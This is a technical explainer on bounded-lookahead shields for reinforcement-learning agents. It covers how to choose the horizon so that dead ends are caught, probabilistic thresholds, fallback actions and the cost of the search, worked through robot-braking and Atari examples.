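# Choosing the Lookahead Horizon of a Reinforcement-Learning Shield

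## What does a bounded-lookahead shield compute before each action?

A shield blocks or replaces a reinforcement-learning agent's actions when they would break a stated safety property. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to collect more reward. To learn this way, it has to try actions whose consequences it has not yet experienced, and some of these cause collisions. Training does not remove this risk, because even an agent that acts on its best current knowledge has no guarantee against unsafe actions, as the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out. A shield provides that guarantee during and after training.

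Each time the agent has to act, a bounded-lookahead shield works out what could follow from each available action over the next *h* steps, where *h* is the horizon and the action itself is the first step. It blocks actions that lead to unsafe outcomes within those steps and ignores anything later.

The search needs a model of the environment, or a simulator. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a robot hitting a wall. A state that violates the property is unsafe. A dead end is a state that is not yet unsafe but from which no choice of actions can guarantee avoiding an unsafe one. These labels depend on the model, so if it classifies a harmful state as harmless, the shield will let the agent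 enter it.

For example, a robot drives down a corridor towards a wall. Its state is its speed, from 0 to 4 cells per step, and the number of free cells ahead. At each step it can brake (one cell per step slower, down to 0), hold its speed, or accelerate (one faster, up to 4). It then moves as many cells as its new speed, and it hits the wall if fewer cells are free. If it accelerates from speed 2 with 5 free cells, it moves 3 cells and is then at speed 3 with 2 free cells. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but it is in a dead end, because even full braking would carry it 2 cells and then 1 more.

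### One decision from start to finish

With a horizon of *h* = 3 and three actions available at each step, the shield expands the current state (speed 2, 5 free cells) through all 27 possible action sequences. It labels every state it reaches as safe or unsafe, then works backwards from the end. A state is 0-step safe if it is labelled safe. It is *k*-step safe if it is labelled safe and the agent has at least one action there after which every possible next state is (*k* − 1)-step safe. The shield allows an action in the current state if every next state that the action can produce is (*h* − 1)-step safe, which in this example means 2-step safe.

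In the robot example, braking and holding pass the check, but accelerating fails. After accelerating, the robot crashes in the second step if it doesn't brake and in the third step even if it does. With a horizon of 2, accelerating would have passed, because a robot that brakes in the second step hasn't collided by the end of that step, though it is right against the wall and moving at speed 2.

After the check, a pre-shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and overrides the choice if it isn't allowed. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, shielded neural networks trained to play Atari console games. These networks score all the actions, so the shield could take the highest-scoring action that passed the check. If the robot's policy ranks accelerating first and holding speed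 second, the robot holds its speed because accelerating failed the check. At the next step, the shield searches again from the new state.

### Some continuation or every continuation

The rule above passes an action if *some* continuation after it is safe, whereas a stricter rule requires *every* continuation to be safe. The two rules are easy to confuse but give very different shields. The table applies both to the robot at speed 2 with 5 free cells and a horizon of 3. Braking twice is the most cautious continuation, and accelerating twice is the riskiest.

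| First action | State after it | Then brake twice | Then accelerate twice | Some continuation safe? | Every continuation safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | speed 1, 4 free | stops, 4 free | crash in step 3 | yes | no |
| Hold | speed 2, 3 free | stops, 2 free | crash in step 3 | yes | no |
| Accelerate | speed 3, 2 free | crash in step 3 | crash in step 2 | no | no |

The some-continuation check blocks one action, while the every-continuation check blocks all three, including braking, because a robot that brakes now could still accelerate twice and crash. With 6 free cells instead of 5, the some-continuation check would allow all three actions and the every-continuation check would allow only braking.

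*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) considers a probabilistic form of the stricter rule and identifies two drawbacks: it can leave the agent with no allowed action, and it can restrict the agent too much. In return, the rule gives a guarantee that holds regardless of the agent's later choices. That guarantee would matter if the shield might be absent for the next few steps. It matters less when the shield runs at every step, because the shield can block the second acceleration when the agent attempts it.

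Giacobbe and Kroening's paper contains both versions. Its introduction describes a shield that picks an action "whose traces are all labelled as safe", where a trace is one possible course of the game. Its formal definition uses the some-continuation check, which forbids an action only if it cannot be continued into a safe path of the given length. The definition is the better guide to the method, because a shield that followed the introduction's wording would block a great deal of ordinary play.

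The agent controls its own later actions, so a guarantee needs only one good choice at each point, but it has to cover every outcome of that choice because the agent does not control chance or other agents. Giacobbe and Kroening could check for a single safe path because an Atari game, once started, is deterministic and each action has one outcome. When an action can have several outcomes, following a safe path may depend on luck, so the check has to take the recursive form given earlier.

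A shield's permissiveness is how much it allows. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines a minimally interfering shield as one that steps in only when the action would make it impossible to guarantee safety. Given a correct model, the some-continuation check never blocks more than such a shield, because if the agent can stay safe forever after an action, it can also stay safe for *h* steps. The check's only mistakes are allowing actions that lead to dead ends too deep for the horizon. The next section covers how deep those dead ends can be.

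### Probabilities and thresholds

A check that covers every outcome treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a shield may therefore block most actions. The probabilistic version replaces each action's yes-or-no label with the greatest probability of staying out of unsafe states for *h* steps, assuming the agent makes the safest choices after that action.

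Write V(*k*, *s*) for the greatest probability of staying safe for *k* steps from state *s*, and Q(*k*, *s*, *a*) for the same probability when the agent takes action *a* first. V is 0 in an unsafe state, and V(0, *s*) is 1 in any other. For the rest:

- Q(*k*, *s*, *a*) = the sum, over all next states *s′*, of the probability of reaching *s′* times V(*k* − 1, *s′*)
- V(*k*, *s*) = the largest Q(*k*, *s*, *a*) among the available actions, if *s* is not unsafe

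On a slippery floor, each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the speed unchanged. Holding leaves the robot at speed 2 with 3 free cells, and it then tries to brake. If the brake works (probability 0.9), the robot cannot crash in the one step that remains. If it fails (probability 0.1), the robot has 1 free cell and must brake successfully on the next attempt, which has probability 0.9. Holding therefore scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The same calculation gives 0.999 for braking and 0 for accelerating.

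The shield then needs a threshold. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use an absolute one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield allows every action whose probability of staying safe is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the risk the designer accepts. The robot may brake or hold when θ = 0.02, but may only brake when θ = 0.005.

Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the safest action's risk, where δ is between 0 and 1. A higher δ makes the shield stricter. The robot's risks are 0.001 for braking, 0.01 for holding and 1 for accelerating. At δ = 0.5, the shield blocks holding because 0.005 exceeds 0.001. At δ = 0.05, it allows holding but still blocks accelerating. The rule adapts to situations in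 which every action is somewhat dangerous. But if the safest action carries no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that carries some risk, however small.

Neither threshold limits the risk of a whole run, because each applies to one decision at a time and ignores the risks already taken. Heck and colleagues give an example in which the safest policy reaches a bad state with probability 0.1. The agent has two chances to take a riskier action, and a shield with a relative threshold can allow both. An agent that takes both reaches the bad state with probability 0.271.

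Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can keep total risk under a limit without ever interfering with a policy that respects the limit. In their counterexample, the limit is 0.5, and chance sends the agent to one of two places, each of which offers a fatal action. A policy that would take the fatal action in only one place stays within the limit, but under a policy that would take it in both, the agent is certain to die. The shield observes only the place where the agent arrived, so it cannot distinguish between these policies. A designer who needs to limit total risk therefore has to accept a shield that sometimes blocks a policy that respects the limit.

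Besides saving computing time, a finite horizon helps the shield rank actions by risk. Over an unlimited future, the probability of an eventual violation is often 1 for every action, so it cannot be used to rank them. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows.

### When every action fails

A some-continuation check or an absolute threshold can reject every action, typically because the agent has already entered a dead end that lay beyond the horizon a few steps earlier. The shield then needs a fallback, and published designs differ. Giacobbe and Kroening's shield reverts to the agent's original policy. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) falls back on the safest available action. Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose probability of staying safe is within a margin κ of the best. The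 survey also mentions fixed emergency actions, such as braking or landing. A relative threshold needs no separate fallback because the safest action always passes.

A relative threshold can still allow every action when none is safe. If the robot is at speed 3 with 2 free cells and the horizon is 3, all three actions have a probability of 0 of staying safe, so they tie for safest and the threshold allows them all. Yet if the brakes grip, a braking robot touches the wall at speed 1, while an accelerating one hits it at speed 4. The probability of a violation doesn't measure how severe it is. For a physical machine, a fixed emergency action seems better in such a state.

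### Computing the answers in advance

An offline shield does this work before the agent runs and stores the results in a table. In the non-probabilistic case, the algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set. When the set stops growing, it contains every dead end at any depth, and at run time the shield only has to look up the current state. The running time is linear in the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of variables and agents in it. For one version of the arcade game Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues cut the model from about 10^50 states to 10^12 by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety. They also limited the horizon to 10 steps, but computing the table for their largest maze still took about six hours on a single processor thread.

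A table is not possible for some environments. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, which can hold 2^1024 different contents, and the rules of each game are hidden inside the emulator, so Giacobbe and Kroening ran the emulator forward from the current state instead. Könighofer and colleagues likewise build a small MDP at run time that contains only the states within reach of the current one, which also suits environments that change or that the designer has not seen. Their agent chooses only at decision states, such as corridor junctions, and the shield computes while the agent travels between them. Shields that work without a full model usually look only a short way ahead. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that probabilistic logic shielding, which needs no complete model, typically looks only one or a few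 steps ahead.

Each step added to the horizon lets the shield recognise dead ends one step further ahead. It also multiplies the number of futures the shield must search, in the worst case by the number of actions times the number of outcomes per action. The agent cannot safely move until the search is done.

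## How far ahead must a shield look to catch every dead end?

A shield catches every dead end if its horizon is at least one step longer than the depth of the deepest one. The depth of a dead end is the smallest number of further steps a search must examine to recognise it. The extra step is needed because the horizon counts the proposed action as its first step.

To find the deepest dead end, start with all the states that are not unsafe and remove the dead ends layer by layer. Write S(*k*) for the set of *k*-step safe states, so that:

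- S(0) = all states that are not unsafe
- S(*k* + 1) = the states in S(0) that have some action whose possible next states all lie in S(*k*)

The robot in the previous section had speeds from 0 to 4 cells per step. If it brakes from speed 4, it moves 3 cells, then 2, then 1, so it needs 6 free cells to stop. The table sorts the robot's dead ends by depth.

| Speed | Free cells needed to stop | Dead ends of depth 1 | Dead ends of depth 2 | Dead ends of depth 3 |
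|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0 free | none | none |
| 3 | 3 | 0 or 1 free | 2 free | none |
| 4 | 6 | 0, 1 or 2 free | 3 or 4 free | 5 free |

S(1) excludes the six dead ends of depth 1. S(2) also excludes the three of depth 2, and S(3) also excludes the one of depth 3. S(4) is the same as S(3) because the robot has room to stop in every remaining state.

The sets never grow as *k* increases. S(1) lies inside S(0) by definition. If S(*k*) lies inside S(*k* − 1), then an action that leads only into S(*k*) also leads only into S(*k* − 1), so S(*k* + 1) lies inside S(*k*). In a finite model the shrinking has to stop, because each time the set shrinks it loses at least one state. Once two consecutive sets are equal, all later ones are equal too, because the same rule produces each set from the one before. Let *k*∗ be the first *k* at which S(*k* + 1) = S(*k*).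 For the robot, *k*∗ = 3.

S(*k*∗) contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. From each of these states, some action keeps the agent in S(*k*∗) whatever the outcome, and the agent can choose such an action at every step. An agent that can stay safe forever can also stay safe for any number of steps, so its state belongs to every set in the sequence, including S(*k*∗). So the dead ends are the states in S(0) but outside S(*k*∗), and *k*∗ is the depth of the deepest one. Control engineers call S(*k*∗) the maximal controlled invariant set. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses the same argument to prove that the sequence stops for a class of finite systems.

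### Why a deep enough shield works and a shallower one can fail

Suppose *h* − 1 is at least *k*∗ and the agent starts in S(*k*∗). The shield allows an action only if every possible next state lies in S(*h* − 1), which equals S(*k*∗).

1. At least one action passes, because every state in S(*k*∗) has an action that keeps the agent in S(*k*∗).
2. Whichever allowed action the agent takes, its next state is in S(*k*∗).
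3. The same reasoning applies at the next step, and at every step after that.

So the agent never enters a dead end, and the shield never has to block every action. The proof assumes that the model is correct, the shield runs at every step, and the starting state isn't already a dead end.

If *h* − 1 is smaller than *k*∗, then S(*h* − 1) still contains dead ends, and the shield may let the agent into one. For example, the robot is at speed 4 with 9 free cells ahead, and the horizon is 3. Holding its speed leaves 5 free cells, which is enough to brake for two steps without a crash, so holding passes the check. At the next step, the search reaches one step further, and every action fails the check. The robot brakes as hard as it can but hits the wall at speed 1. A horizon of 4 would have blocked the hold.

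*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the same failure with a robot that looks two squares ahead. The robot can avoid a nearby vat of acid but can step onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat further away.

A horizon of *k*∗ + 1 is always enough, but some agents need less. A dead end matters only if the agent can enter it from a state that is not a dead end. If the robot's motor limited it to speed 3, it could not enter the dead ends at speed 4, and a horizon of 3 would be enough.

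### A robot braking from 2 m/s

With physical units, the required horizon follows from the stopping time. Suppose a robot has a top speed of 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and chooses an action every 0.1 s. There is a wall ahead, and the robot brakes fully whenever the shield blocks all its actions. Each braking step takes 0.1 m/s off its speed, so stopping from full speed takes 20 steps, or 2 seconds, and the robot covers 2 metres in that time.

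A horizon of 21 is therefore enough. It covers the proposed action and 20 more steps, and a robot that can brake for 20 steps without hitting the wall will have stopped by then. A horizon of 20 would miss some dead ends. For example, a robot moving at 2 m/s with 1.997 metres free can brake for 19 steps and cover 1.995 metres, but it is still moving at 0.1 m/s and hits the wall in the next step.

With a horizon of 5, the shield allows a robot at full speed to hold that speed for one more step when it has 0.92 metres free, even though it is already more than a metre past the last point where it could have stopped. The hold leaves 0.72 metres, exactly the distance covered by the four braking steps left in the check. At the next step, the check includes a fifth braking step, which would take the total to 0.875 metres, so every action fails the check. The robot brakes for four steps and reaches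 the wall at 1.6 m/s.

The same reasoning gives the worst case for any horizon *h* up to 21. Every state the shield lets the robot enter leaves room for *h* − 1 braking steps. A robot that enters one at full speed therefore loses at least 0.1(*h* − 1) m/s before it reaches the wall, so the worst impact speed is 2 − 0.1(*h* − 1) m/s.

| Horizon | Time searched after the proposed action | Worst impact speed | Impact energy compared with a full-speed crash |
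|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 2.0 m/s | 100% |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 1.6 m/s | 64% |
| 11 | 1.0 s | 1.0 m/s | 25% |
| 16 | 1.5 s | 0.5 m/s | 6% |
| 21 | 2.0 s | no impact | 0% |

A horizon that is too short can still make a collision less severe here. At *h* = 11, the robot can still hit the wall, but with only a quarter of the energy. This benefit depends on what the shield does when every action fails. If it reverts to the agent's original policy, like the shield built by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, the robot could hit the wall at 2 m/s with any horizon below 21.

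The number of steps also depends on how often the robot acts. If it chose an action every 0.05 s, it would still need 2 seconds to stop, but the shield would need a horizon of 41 steps. In general, the required horizon is one more than the top speed divided by the speed lost per braking step, rounded up. An exhaustive search through 21 steps may take too much computation, but capping the robot's speed at 1 m/s reduces the required horizon from 21 steps to 11.

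### When is there a deepest dead end?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) starts from a similar example, in which a driver can accelerate, brake or do neither. The time the car takes to stop limits how far ahead the driver has to plan. This limit works for a fixed obstacle, but it is less clear with other traffic, because another vehicle can hit a stopped car.

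They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to one. In a deterministic model, this is the same as a dead end. Their central assumption is that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps H∗, whatever the agent does. The smallest such H∗ is *k*∗.

Their method is not a shield. It trains the agent partly on simulated futures and gives it a penalty *C* at every step after a violation. H∗ determines how large the penalty must be, because an agent in an irrecoverable state may collect up to H∗ steps of high reward before the violation. Their condition is

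*C* > (*r*max − *r*min) / γ^H∗ − *r*max

where *r*max and *r*min are the largest and smallest rewards per step and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 0.11 if H∗ is 10 and about 1.73 if H∗ is 100.

H∗ is usually unknown. Thomas and colleagues treat the length of their simulated futures as a setting that should ideally exceed H∗. They tried 5 and 10 steps and used 10. Very long simulations would let model errors accumulate.

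In a finite model the assumption always holds, but *k*∗ may be too large to be useful. For example, a drone may have flown too far to reach any landing site with 30 minutes of battery left. If it makes a decision every 0.1 s, it is in a dead end 18,000 steps deep, although it will fly normally for most of that time.

Depth can also vary widely between safety properties of similar systems. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues call a property of an Atari game shallow if every violation comes at most 10 frames after a state from which the agent could still have stayed safe. In Assault, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, but the player can prevent this by not firing in the last frame before it happens. In Bowling, a throw that misses all the pins takes place hundreds of frames before the miss, so a horizon that is ample for preventing overheating in Assault is too short to prevent the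 miss.

With infinitely many states, the sets may keep shrinking forever. Suppose a balancing robot's tilt doubles at every step, its motors can then correct the result by up to 1 degree, and it falls if its tilt exceeds 3 degrees. At a tilt of 1 degree it can hold its position, because doubling gives 2 degrees and the motors take off 1. From any larger tilt it must eventually fall. S(0) contains tilts up to 3 degrees, S(1) up to 2, S(2) up to 1.5, S(3) up to 1.25 and so on. The largest tilt in each set approaches 1 degree but never reaches it, so there is no maximum number of steps from a dead end to a fall, and the assumption of Thomas and colleagues fails.

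This is a general difficulty in computing controlled invariant sets. *Controlled invariant sets* (2021) notes that the standard method is not guaranteed to stop and works poorly on systems with many variables. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) lists finite state machines among the special cases in which it can stop. A missing *k*∗ need not be a serious problem, though. A balancing robot at 1.001 degrees falls within 11 steps, and one at 1.000001 degrees within 21, so a modest horizon misses only tilts very close to the limit, and a small safety margin covers those. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) also points to modified versions of the method that stop after finitely many steps and approximate the final set as closely as the designer likes.

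### When outcomes depend on chance

A shield that checks every possible outcome can find deep dead ends that pose almost no danger. On the slippery floor in the previous section, each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1. Since the brakes could fail every time, a moving robot can never guarantee that it will stop, so every moving state is a dead end. At speed 1 with 1,000 free cells, the depth is 1,001. A shield with a long enough horizon would not let the robot set off, but this would not make the robot noticeably safer, because a robot that tried to brake would crash only after 1,001 failures in a row.

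Using probabilities solves this problem, but the calculated risk can grow with the horizon. If every step carries a 0.001 risk of an accident that the agent cannot avoid, the probability of staying safe is about 0.99 over 10 steps, 0.90 over 100 and 0.37 over 1,000. A shield that accepts a total risk of up to 0.02 allows the agent to act with a horizon of 20 but blocks every action with a horizon of 21, even though the situation is the same. A designer who uses an absolute threshold therefore has to choose it together with the horizon.

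Thomas and colleagues outline a version of their assumption for random outcomes. They call a state and action *p*-irrecoverable if the probability of an eventual violation is at least *p* even with the safest later choices. They then assume that, for some horizon and some probability *q*, every such pair leads to a violation within the horizon with probability at least *q*. They did not test this version experimentally. Under this assumption, some of the risk would appear within the horizon, but *q* may be smaller than *p*, so a shield with threshold *p* could still fail to block the action.

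### The same question in bounded model checking

Engineers who check hardware and software designs also need to know how far ahead to search. In bounded model checking, a solver program looks for a run of at most *k* steps that violates a required property. The engineers raise *k* until the solver finds an error or the search becomes impractical. If it finds none, they need to know whether *k* was large enough to rule out errors in longer runs too. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, call such a *k* a completeness threshold.

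The lookahead needed depends on whether the solver has to show that a violation is impossible or that it is inevitable. To show that no run reaches an unsafe state, the solver only has to search far enough to cover every reachable state by its shortest route, so the length of the longest of these routes is enough. But a state is a dead end only if a violation is inevitable from it. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, show that the bound needed to prove an event inevitable is the length of the longest run that avoids it. Likewise, in a deterministic model, the longest time the agent can put off the violation determines the depth of a dead end.

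A run that starts in a dead end cannot visit the same state twice before the violation. If it did, the agent could repeat that loop forever and stay safe, so the starting state would not be a dead end. The length of the longest path without a repeated state, which Clarke and colleagues call the recurrence diameter, is therefore an upper bound on *k*∗.

This bound can be very loose. In a corridor with 1,000 free cells, the grid robot can move towards the wall at speed 1 and pass through 1,000 different states, yet its *k*∗ is only 3. The bound is also hard to compute. Clarke and colleagues point out that finding the longest loop-free path is NP-complete in the size of the state graph, so no known method is fast on all large graphs. Removing dead ends layer by layer takes time linear in the size of the model, which makes it the better choice for a designer who can store the whole model.

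These bounds are manageable for some designs. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which about a quarter of the hardware components had a diameter below 20. The diameter is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between any two reachable states. They name counters as the main cause of extremely long loop-free paths in hardware. The drone's battery also acts as a counter, since it goes through thousands of levels without repeating one.

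### Why finding the exact depth can be as hard as building the offline shield

The direct way to find *k*∗ is to compute S(0), S(1) and so on until two consecutive sets are equal. The final set separates all dead ends from all safe states. An offline shield stores this same information, so a designer who can finish the computation no longer needs a bounded-lookahead shield.

Finding *k*∗ by any other method is at least about as hard as deciding whether any chosen state is a dead end, which is the question the offline shield answers. Take a model with *N* states that are not unsafe, and let *s* be one of them. Add a corridor of *N* new states, each with a single action that leads to the next, and let the last one lead to *s*. If *s* is a dead end, the entrance to the corridor is a dead end of depth greater than *N*, so *k*∗ exceeds *N*. If *s* is not a dead end, the corridor contains none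 either, and *k*∗ is at most *N* because each layer removes at least one of the original states. Finding *k*∗ therefore also determines whether *s* is a dead end, and the corridor adds little to the description of the model because a counter can represent it. Clarke and colleagues similarly note that finding the smallest completeness threshold is at least as hard as solving the original checking problem.

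In practice, a designer needs only an upper bound on *k*∗. The designer can get a good one from the robot's stopping time, without any search, by using knowledge about braking that a general method for state graphs leaves out.

### Ending the search in a state that is safe for ever

A shield doesn't need a deeper search if it allows an action only when the agent can then reach, within the horizon, a state known to be safe for ever, such as standing still before a fixed wall. The agent can stay there, so no danger beyond the horizon can force a violation. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) similarly builds sets outwards from a resting state, and the agent can remain in each of them for ever, even if the computation stops early. However, the shield also blocks safe actions after which the agent could not come to rest within the horizon. With a horizon of 5,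 the robot must be able to stop within four steps of any action, so if it starts from rest it can never exceed 0.4 m/s, even far from the wall.

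## How does the cost of one decision grow with the horizon and the number of actions?

In the worst case, the computation needed for one decision grows exponentially with the horizon. If the agent has *n* actions at every step and each action has one outcome, there are n^h possible paths of *h* steps. Giacobbe and Kroening give this bound for their Atari shield. An Atari game accepts 18 actions in every state, so there are 5,832 paths at a horizon of 3, 1,889,568 at a horizon of 5 and about 3.6 trillion at a horizon of 10.

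A simulator works one step at a time, so simulated steps measure the cost better than paths do. If the shield can save a state and continue from it several times, paths that begin with the same actions share those steps, and the total is a geometric sum:

n + n² + … + n^h = n(n^h − 1) / (n − 1)

For 18 actions and a horizon of 5, this comes to 2,000,718 steps, 6% more than the number of paths, because the last layer of the search contains nearly all the steps. With 3 actions, the total is about 1.5 times the number of paths. A shield that had to replay every path from the current state would need h · n^h steps, or 9.4 million in the Atari example.

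If each action has *b* possible outcomes, every step multiplies the number of paths by *nb*. A horizon of *h* then gives (nb)^h paths, and *nb* replaces *n* in the sum. If actions have different numbers of outcomes, the multiplier is the total number of outcomes across all actions. On the slippery floor, braking has two outcomes while holding and accelerating have one each, so the multiplier is 4 and a horizon of 3 gives at most 64 paths. Adding other agents raises *b* quickly because each combination of their moves is a separate outcome. Two other robots with four moves each give every action 16 outcomes, so a robot with three actions has 48 branches per step.

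### When does a search reach the worst case?

In a deterministic system, one safe path is enough to pass an action, so the shield needs only *h* steps if it tries that path first. In an Atari game with a horizon of 5, a post-shield that checks a single proposed action could finish after 5 steps, and a pre-shield that checks all 18 actions could finish after 90. To reject an action, the shield has to rule out every continuation. It needs the full count of steps when every path stays safe until its last step and then fails.

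Giacobbe and Kroening observe that unsafe states are relatively rare and that a safe path usually turns up quickly. The average search can therefore check far fewer than n^h action sequences. But the longest searches tend to occur when the agent is close to danger, because few continuations are safe there. A shield designed around the average search time may respond too late in these situations.

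A better search order can't remove the exponential worst case in general. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) prove this for planners that can only query a simulator, in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. Their example is a binary tree of depth *H* with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so a planner that reliably finds it needs a number of queries proportional to 2^H. The same construction applies to safety if every leaf but one is a collision. The root is then *H*-step safe because of a single path, which the shield can find only by trying leaves. The shield can do better only if the environment has some structure it can use or if a weaker answer is acceptable.

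### How deep can the shield search before the deadline?

With a budget of *B* simulated steps and *n* actions, an exhaustive search reaches a depth of about log *B* / log *n*, or log *B* / log(*nb*) when each action has *b* possible outcomes. If the simulator runs 100,000 steps a second and the shield has 0.1 s to answer, the budget is 10,000 steps. The first formula then gives 3.2 for 18 actions and 8.4 for 3 actions, so the shield can complete horizons of 3 and 8.

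A simulator ten times faster adds 1 / log₁₀ n steps to the depth, which is about 0.8 steps with 18 actions and 2.1 with 3. The table uses the exact geometric sum and counts only completed horizons.

| Budget in simulated steps | 18 actions | 3 actions with 2 outcomes each | 3 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 10,000,000 | 5 | 8 | 14 |

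With 18 actions, the first tenfold increase in the budget does not lengthen the horizon, because a horizon of 4 takes 111,150 steps. Reducing the number of actions can lengthen the horizon more than faster hardware does. If an Atari shield could treat the 18 actions as 3 groups whose members have the same effect on safety, it would reach a horizon of 8 on the original budget, further than it gets with 18 actions on a budget a thousand times larger.

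The robot that brakes from 2 m/s needs a horizon of 21. If it can brake, hold or accelerate at each step, an exhaustive search takes about 15.7 billion simulated steps, or nearly 44 hours of computing for a decision due in 0.1 s. Capping its speed at 1 m/s lowers the horizon to 11 and the search to 265,719 steps, which take 2.7 s, still 27 times the time available. Choosing an action every 0.05 s at 2 m/s raises the horizon to 41 and the search to about 5 × 10^19 steps, and it halves the time available for each decision.

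### What if different paths lead to the same state?

The tree search examines every path separately, even when two paths end in the same state. Starting from speed 2, the grid robot can hold, then brake, then accelerate, or brake, then accelerate, then hold. Both sequences move it 5 cells and leave it at speed 2, so the same actions are safe after either one. A shield that checks for repeated states can examine this shared state once.

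After three steps, the robot's 27 action sequences lead to 21 different states if the wall is far enough away, so merging identical states saves little. After ten steps, the robot has one of five speeds and has moved between 0 and 40 cells, so the 59,049 sequences lead to at most 205 states. With a horizon of 10, the shield tries at most 2,850 combinations of state, depth and action in the whole search, whereas searching the tree without merging takes 88,572 steps.

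*Frontier Search* gives a similar comparison for a square grid in which a search may move in any direction except straight back. A depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying the next, generates on the order of 3^r nodes within radius *r*. A breadth-first search that removes duplicates generates on the order of r² nodes, because the radius contains only about that many grid cells. Depth-first search is usually the better choice when few paths lead to the same state, since it stores only the current path, while removing duplicates requires the shield to store the states it has already reached.

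Dynamic programming takes this idea to its end by computing each partial answer once and reusing it. The shield computes the values V(*k*, *s*) defined earlier for one step, then two, and so on up to *h*. In each round it considers every state, every action and every outcome of that action, so the cost is

h × (number of state-action-outcome triples)

With *N* states, this is at most h · N · n · b. Once the states are enumerated, doubling the horizon doubles the work. Könighofer and colleagues use a version of this for the small models they build at run time. They label each state with the number of turns since the start, so no state can lead back to itself, which makes the probabilities efficient to compute.

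Evaluating every state takes fewer calculations than a tree search only if the state space is small or the horizon is long. A corridor with up to 1,000 free cells and five speeds has 5,005 states, so one round covers 15,015 state-action pairs. At a horizon of 10, that makes 150,150 calculations, more than the tree search requires. From a horizon of 11, the full evaluation requires fewer calculations than the tree search, and like an offline shield, it covers every state in the corridor.

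A shield has to be recomputed when its model changes. Brorholt and colleagues know from the start which transitions are possible, but estimate their probabilities while the agent trains. As the estimates improve, they compute new shields with PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models. For such a shield, a longer horizon adds computation at every update, so the total also depends on how often the shield is updated.

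Merging states also helps the robot that brakes from 2 m/s. If accelerating adds 0.1 m/s per time step, its speed has 21 possible values and each movement is a multiple of 5 mm, up to 20 cm. With a horizon of 21, the search then needs at most about 530,000 steps instead of 15.7 billion. That many steps would still take 5.3 s, so the shield would miss its deadline.

The cost depends heavily on which variables the model includes in a state. If a state includes the number of times the robot has accelerated, paths that reach the same position and speed may remain separate, even though the count doesn't affect whether the robot can stop. Leaving out such variables, as Jansen and colleagues did with their Pac-Man model, shrinks the table and lets more paths merge.

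Computation can also grow exponentially with the horizon in shields that don't search paths one by one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes shields that evaluate safety rules through a compiled circuit. In Pac-Man, the rules need additional sensors to look further ahead, each detecting whether a ghost is a given number of cells away. The circuit's size and evaluation time both grew exponentially with the horizon.

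### What if the agent rarely has to choose?

A step multiplies the number of paths only if more than one action or outcome is possible there. If each path contains at most *d* decision states and the outcomes are deterministic, there are at most n^d paths of *h* steps, so one decision requires computing at most h · n^d steps. In a corridor, for example, extending the horizon by one step only makes each path one step longer, until the horizon passes a junction and the number of paths multiplies.

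A designer can reduce the number of simulated steps by making the agent hold each action for longer. Suppose the robot that brakes from 2 m/s commits to each action for four steps, or 0.4 s. Its horizon then covers six choices, the proposed action followed by five of braking. With three actions available at each choice, checking every sequence takes 4 × (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729) = 4,368 simulated steps, which fits the budget of 10,000. The shield also has four times as long between decisions. However, the robot has to stay farther from the wall. To continue at full speed, it needs 2.8 metres free, compared with 2.2 metres when it can choose again after 0.1 s.

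Könighofer and colleagues analyse the computation needed for one decision in a two-player version of the arcade game Snake. Each player steers a snake whose body follows its head through a network of corridors, and the shield must keep the agent's snake from hitting the other snake or itself. The snakes choose a direction only at crossings. Let *l* be the length of each snake, n_a the number of decision states that the agent's snake can reach within *h* steps, and n_e the same number for its opponent.

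To bound the number of states, consider what a state has to record. The step count takes at most *h* values. The agent's snake can bend at up to n_a crossings, and each bend can be at one of at most *l* places along its body, which gives at most l^(n_a) arrangements. The opponent's snake has at most l^(n_e). The snakes advance together, so one step count serves both, and the number of states is in

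O(h · l^(n_a) · l^(n_e))

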